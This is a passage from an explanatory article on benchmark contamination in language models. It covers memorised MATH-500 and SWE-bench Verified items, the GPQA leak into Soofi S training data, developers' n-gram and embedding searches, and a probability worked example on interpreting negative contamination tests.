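Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60 percent of the text, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Some of those answers may have been recalled, but once a model has written out the missing part of a question, it can also solve the problem in the ordinary way. Qwen2.5-Math is good at solving problems, and it also did better than Llama on the new benchmarks, where recall couldn't help.

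We can't tell how far off the MATH-500 score is without knowing how many of the recited problems the model would otherwise get wrong. In Lan and colleagues' zero-reasoning audit, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored only 1.6 points higher on the published MATH-500 problems than on the renumbered ones. The two versions of the model may differ in what they remember, and the gap could be larger with full reasoning, but a model can recite a large part of a benchmark and gain little from it.

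To look for an effect on performance, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. They conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 because they brought out memorised answers. That is plausible, but the new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, so novelty was not their only difference from MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also only brought the model back to the score it already reached without the chat formatting. These results don't show how many points contamination added to the original score.

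A direct way to get such a number is to remove the matching items and score the model again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this after fine-tuning several models to reason in Greek. They found that 175 of the 450 items in their logic test, or 38.9 percent, shared a 13-gram with the training data. Removing these items changed the models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Part of the change could come from the removed items being easier or harder than the rest, and testing a model with no exposure to them would have helped separate that effect from contamination. Even so, no one could have predicted from the match rate alone whether a score would change by 1 point or 20.

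### What did the models reproduce from SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The human programmers' fix is called the gold patch.

When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, it based the decision partly on a search for memorised tasks in three models. GPT-5, which was given each task's description, gold patch and tests, questioned each model about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published one example for each model.

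| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's ID and part of its one-line description | The full line, and the code that the fix added to Django, a web framework |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's ID and the subject of the problem | The file, the function, a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID | Details of the description, and the changes to Django with their line numbers |

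The Claude example is weaker evidence than it appears that Claude had seen the Astropy fix. The fix deleted the lines that Claude reproduced, so they were in every earlier copy of the file. Claude could have learned them from ordinary source code, and a model being tested gets that file anyway.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini reproduced code that the fixes added, which is better evidence that their training data included the solutions. The solutions could have come from outside the benchmark, because later versions of Django contain the same code and the project's public discussions show the changes. Where the solutions came from makes little difference to the score.

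OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. This is the clearest sign in the audit that exposure helped a model pass a test. Release notes are worded differently from the task and the patch and may share no long run of text with either, so a search for copies of the task would probably have missed them.

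The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, but exposure may have raised the score by more or less than 6.2 points. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing requirements, and exposure may also have helped with tasks that looked easier. OpenAI says that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but doesn't estimate by how much.

The benchmark also contained errors that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. Most of the faulty tests either rejected correct solutions or checked for features missing from the task description. Because these faults and the contamination push scores in opposite directions, we can't tell from the audit whether a given model's overall score was too high or too low.

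OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases there and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a further audit and estimates that about 30 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. The small number of matches was a fair reason to prefer SWE-bench Pro on contamination, but it was not evidence about the quality of the tests.

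### How did GPQA get into Soofi S?

In July 2026 a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English. Its training data included rewritten copies of a benchmark the consortium used to evaluate it, and nobody discovered this by testing the model.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how GPQA test questions got into QA-base, the team's dataset of paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. The team meant to use only training splits, the parts of a benchmark that its creators set aside for practice. GPQA doesn't have one. Its creators published all the questions as test material in a single split, and the hosting site Hugging Face labels a single split "train" by default. The team's software chose data by label, so it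 took the test questions, and QA-base ended up with paraphrases of them in English and machine-translated German.

The copies went into the second phase of training, when the team switched to higher-quality data. During this phase the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, or 22 more correct answers. The team was tracking benchmark scores and would have investigated a sudden jump, but the rise was gradual. The model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU during this phase, so the 11.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond looked normal.

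Some of that rise was probably real, since the model was improving at other science questions too. To find out how much, the team would have to repeat the phase without the GPQA copies.

A comparison with another model might have raised suspicion earlier. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, Soofi S originally beat Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. On three other tests of knowledge and science (MMLU-STEM, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge), the two models score within about 1 point of each other. But Soofi S also leads by 15.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems for which the team reports no contamination, so a large lead on one benchmark doesn't prove contamination.

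Shortly after the release, people outside the team looking through the published dataset recognised the GPQA questions. The team confirmed the finding, checked the rest of QA-base, and found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team doesn't report scores on the last three, but it named them so that other people wouldn't misread their own scores.

#### The correction and the defence

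The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and released a corrected version of QA-base. It also withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA. For future training runs, it now checks every dataset against a list of permitted splits it compiles from the original publications, and searches the final training mixture for n-grams shared with its evaluation benchmarks.

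If the list had existed earlier, it would have kept the GPQA questions out of QA-base, regardless of how anyone reworded them afterwards. The n-gram search would have been much less likely to catch them, because QA-base consists of paraphrases by design. It could have found a few, since some GPQA questions contain long technical phrases that a paraphraser might leave unchanged. It would have missed the German copies unless the team also searched with German versions of the questions. Even then it could have missed some, because two translations of the same question can differ in wording.

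Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, presents the incident as evidence that openness works, arguing that outsiders could find the problem only because the data was published. He has a good case, because the scores looked normal and a completion test usually misses paraphrases. The same mistake in a model with secret training data would probably have stayed hidden. But somebody still had to read the right dataset. QA-base was a small collection of benchmark questions with a telling name. Paraphrased test questions scattered through the other 27 trillion tokens would have been much harder to notice.

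The consortium also points out, as The Decoder reports, that the affected data is a tiny fraction of the total. QA-base made up about 0.05 percent of the data for the second phase, which is still some 3 billion tokens. The small percentage is not very reassuring, because how much a model learns about a question depends on how often it sees that question, and 3 billion tokens can include many repetitions.

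A better argument is that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the overall results. A test by someone outside the consortium would be even more convincing. Testing on private questions helps check whether the model is generally as good as the team says, but it can't show what the model's GPQA score would have been without any contamination.

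### What do developers check in 2026?

N-gram searches are still standard, and some developers are open about what these searches miss. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric language models, searched the models' training data for 8-token sequences that also appear in their evaluation benchmarks. After standardizing Arabic spelling, the search flagged any document whose weighted overlap with a test item reached 0.8. It found 111,089 matching records in the main training data, each usually one document. *Jais 3* judged that 95,400 of these matched only text that was not evidence of leakage, such as Quran verses that appear in thousands of documents as well as in the benchmarks. It removed the other 15,689, about 0.01 percent of all records in the main training data.

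The report states that this search can't detect translated or paraphrased test items. This is a large gap for Jais 3, because translated and synthetic text makes up 44 percent of the main training data. Arabic GSM8K, for example, is a translation of an English benchmark. If the training data contained a different translation of the same problem, the two versions might not share any run of eight tokens. We therefore can't infer much from the small number of removals about rewritten copies, especially in the translated and synthetic text, where we would most expect them.

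In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) added a search by meaning for the benchmarks most prone to leakage, including three recent mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond. A full 8-gram search of their fine-tuning data found 26 contaminated pairs, each a test problem and a training example. They then compared embeddings, checked the closest matches by hand, and confirmed another 42. The n-gram search had found only 38 percent of the 68 known pairs, although most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted copies. It would presumably have found an even smaller share if the copies had been more heavily rewritten.

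Chang and colleagues say their checks make large-scale contamination very unlikely but can't rule out all leakage. This conclusion applies only to the data they used to fine-tune an existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Searching that data can't reveal what was in the model's pretraining data.

Matches in the other direction also needed judgement. One of their searches returned 11,874 possible copies of SWE-bench tasks, but they found that generic testing code in a single task had caused the matches, and they kept the examples. Without that inspection, the raw count would have suggested enormous contamination.

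Researchers who use commercial models can't search the training data. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared how twelve models grade student essays from two public collections, one in English and one in Portuguese. To check for contamination, he gave eleven of the models (the provider had withdrawn the twelfth by then) the first 150 words of 50 essays from each collection and measured how closely their continuations followed the originals. As a control, he did the same with synthetic essays written too recently for any of the models to have trained on them. His threshold for flagging a model was an overlap on the real essays more than three standard deviations above the control. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection reached it.

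Sunkavalli claims only an absence of "detectable verbatim memorization" and calls continuation probes weak detectors. He also gave more weight to the Portuguese essays, because they are newer and the English ones have been public since 2012. This is about as careful as a negative result from such a test can be. A positive control, such as a text the models are known to have memorised, could have made the result more informative by showing that the probe can detect memorisation. So could a test of whether the models remember the human grades, since remembering those would help a model agree with the human graders far more than remembering the essays would.

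### A worked example

We can calculate how much a tester learns from a match or from its absence. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a model's training data contains no copies of a benchmark, a 25 percent chance that it contains verbatim copies, and a 25 percent chance that it contains only rewritten copies. Suppose also that our test flags 2 percent of models in the first group, 80 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern we would expect from the experiments on fine-tuned models.

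The overall chance of a match is

0.50 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.010 + 0.200 + 0.025 = 0.235.

To get the probability of each possibility after a match, we divide its part of the sum by the total. For no copies this is 0.010/0.235, or about 4 percent, so the chance of contamination is 96 percent. After no match we do the same with the remaining cases:

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.490 + 0.050 + 0.225 = 0.765.

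| Training data contains | Before the test | After a match | After no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 50% | 4% | 64% |
| Verbatim copies | 25% | 85% | 7% |
| Only rewritten copies | 25% | 11% | 29% |

When the test finds nothing, the chance of verbatim copies falls from 25 to 7 percent, but the chance of rewritten copies rises from 25 to 29 percent. It rises even though the test is slightly more likely to flag rewritten copies than clean data, because the chances of the three possibilities must add up to 100 percent. Most of the probability that verbatim copies lose goes to clean data, and the rest goes to rewritten copies. The odds of rewritten copies against clean data barely change, falling from 0.50 to 0.46.

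Overall, contamination is still 36 percent likely after a negative result. We can see which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Contamination likely after a match | Contamination likely after no match |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 96% | 36% |
| The test flags all verbatim copies | 96% | 31% |
| The test flags only 10% of verbatim copies | 83% | 48% |
| The test flags 10% of clean models | 82% | 38% |
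| Starting chances: 90% no copies, 5% verbatim, 5% rewritten | 71% | 6% |
| Starting chances: 10% no copies, 20% verbatim, 70% rewritten | 99% | 87% |

Perfecting the test for verbatim copies lowers the chance of contamination after no match only from 36 to 31 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from rewritten copies. If the test is poor even at finding verbatim copies, as Fu and colleagues and Mathis found with ordinary pretraining data, finding no match lowers the chance of contamination only from 50 percent before the test to 48 percent after it.

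The last row may be the most realistic for an old, popular benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found something close to each MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, though they used a broad definition of a copy. Someone who is 90 percent sure of contamination before the test should still be 87 percent sure after a negative result.

A second test of the same kind doesn't help much either. If it has the same error rates, makes its errors independently of the first, and also finds nothing, the chance of verbatim copies drops to about 1 percent, but the chance of rewritten copies stays at 29 percent. In practice, two completion tests would tend to fail on the same models, so the second would add even less.

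A test that also detects rewritten copies is far more informative. For example, such a test might flag 80 percent of contaminated models, however the copies are worded, and 5 percent of clean ones. If the first test has found nothing and the errors are again independent, a negative result from this second test lowers the chance of contamination from 36 to 11 percent. The zero-reasoning probe and performance-gap tests are candidates, but nobody knows their error rates on naturally contaminated models.

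The calculation treats a whole benchmark as either contaminated or not. One copied problem in a thousand would count the same as a complete leak, so even a 96 percent probability of contamination doesn't show how many problems were copied or how much they affected the score.

### What can a report claim?

A report should describe a result in terms of the text that the tester actually compared.

| Result | What it supports | What needs other evidence |
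|---|---|---|
| A model exactly completes many old problems and no comparable new ones | The model trained on the published wording of those problems | How many points this added to its score |
| A model reproduces a solution that was public outside the benchmark | The model saw the solution somewhere | Whether it saw the benchmark, and whether it could have solved the problem anyway |
| A model completes none of the problems | The model didn't recite those problems in response to those prompts | Whether its training data contained copies, especially rewritten ones |
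| An n-gram search of the training data finds nothing | The data that the developer searched has no overlap above the chosen threshold | Whether it contains rewritten copies, and whether other training data contains copies of any kind |

A report of a match is most useful when it says how many items matched, how much text the model had to supply, and how often it did the same on problems it can't have seen. Wu and colleagues give all three, so a reader can tell that the model wasn't just guessing when it exactly completed 273 MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text. OpenAI gives striking examples but doesn't say how many tasks each model reproduced, so a reader can't tell whether recall affected 1 percent of the benchmark or half of it.

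A developer who finds a match can also remove the matching items and score the model again, which takes little effort. Comparing the change in score with the change for a model that had no exposure to the items gives a rough estimate of how much exposure affected the score. This comparison would be difficult for SWE-bench Verified, because all three models that OpenAI tested had been exposed to some of the tasks.

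To interpret a negative result, readers need to know how often the test detects known copies and, separately, how often it detects rewritten ones. Without the second figure, "we found no contamination" can only mean that the developer found no copies in the published wording. A developer who has paraphrased, translated or generated much of the training data should say so next to the result, since this makes rewritten copies more likely. If the developer knows which sources went into the data, as the Soofi S team did, checking where those sources came from can rule out some copies that no comparison of wording would find.
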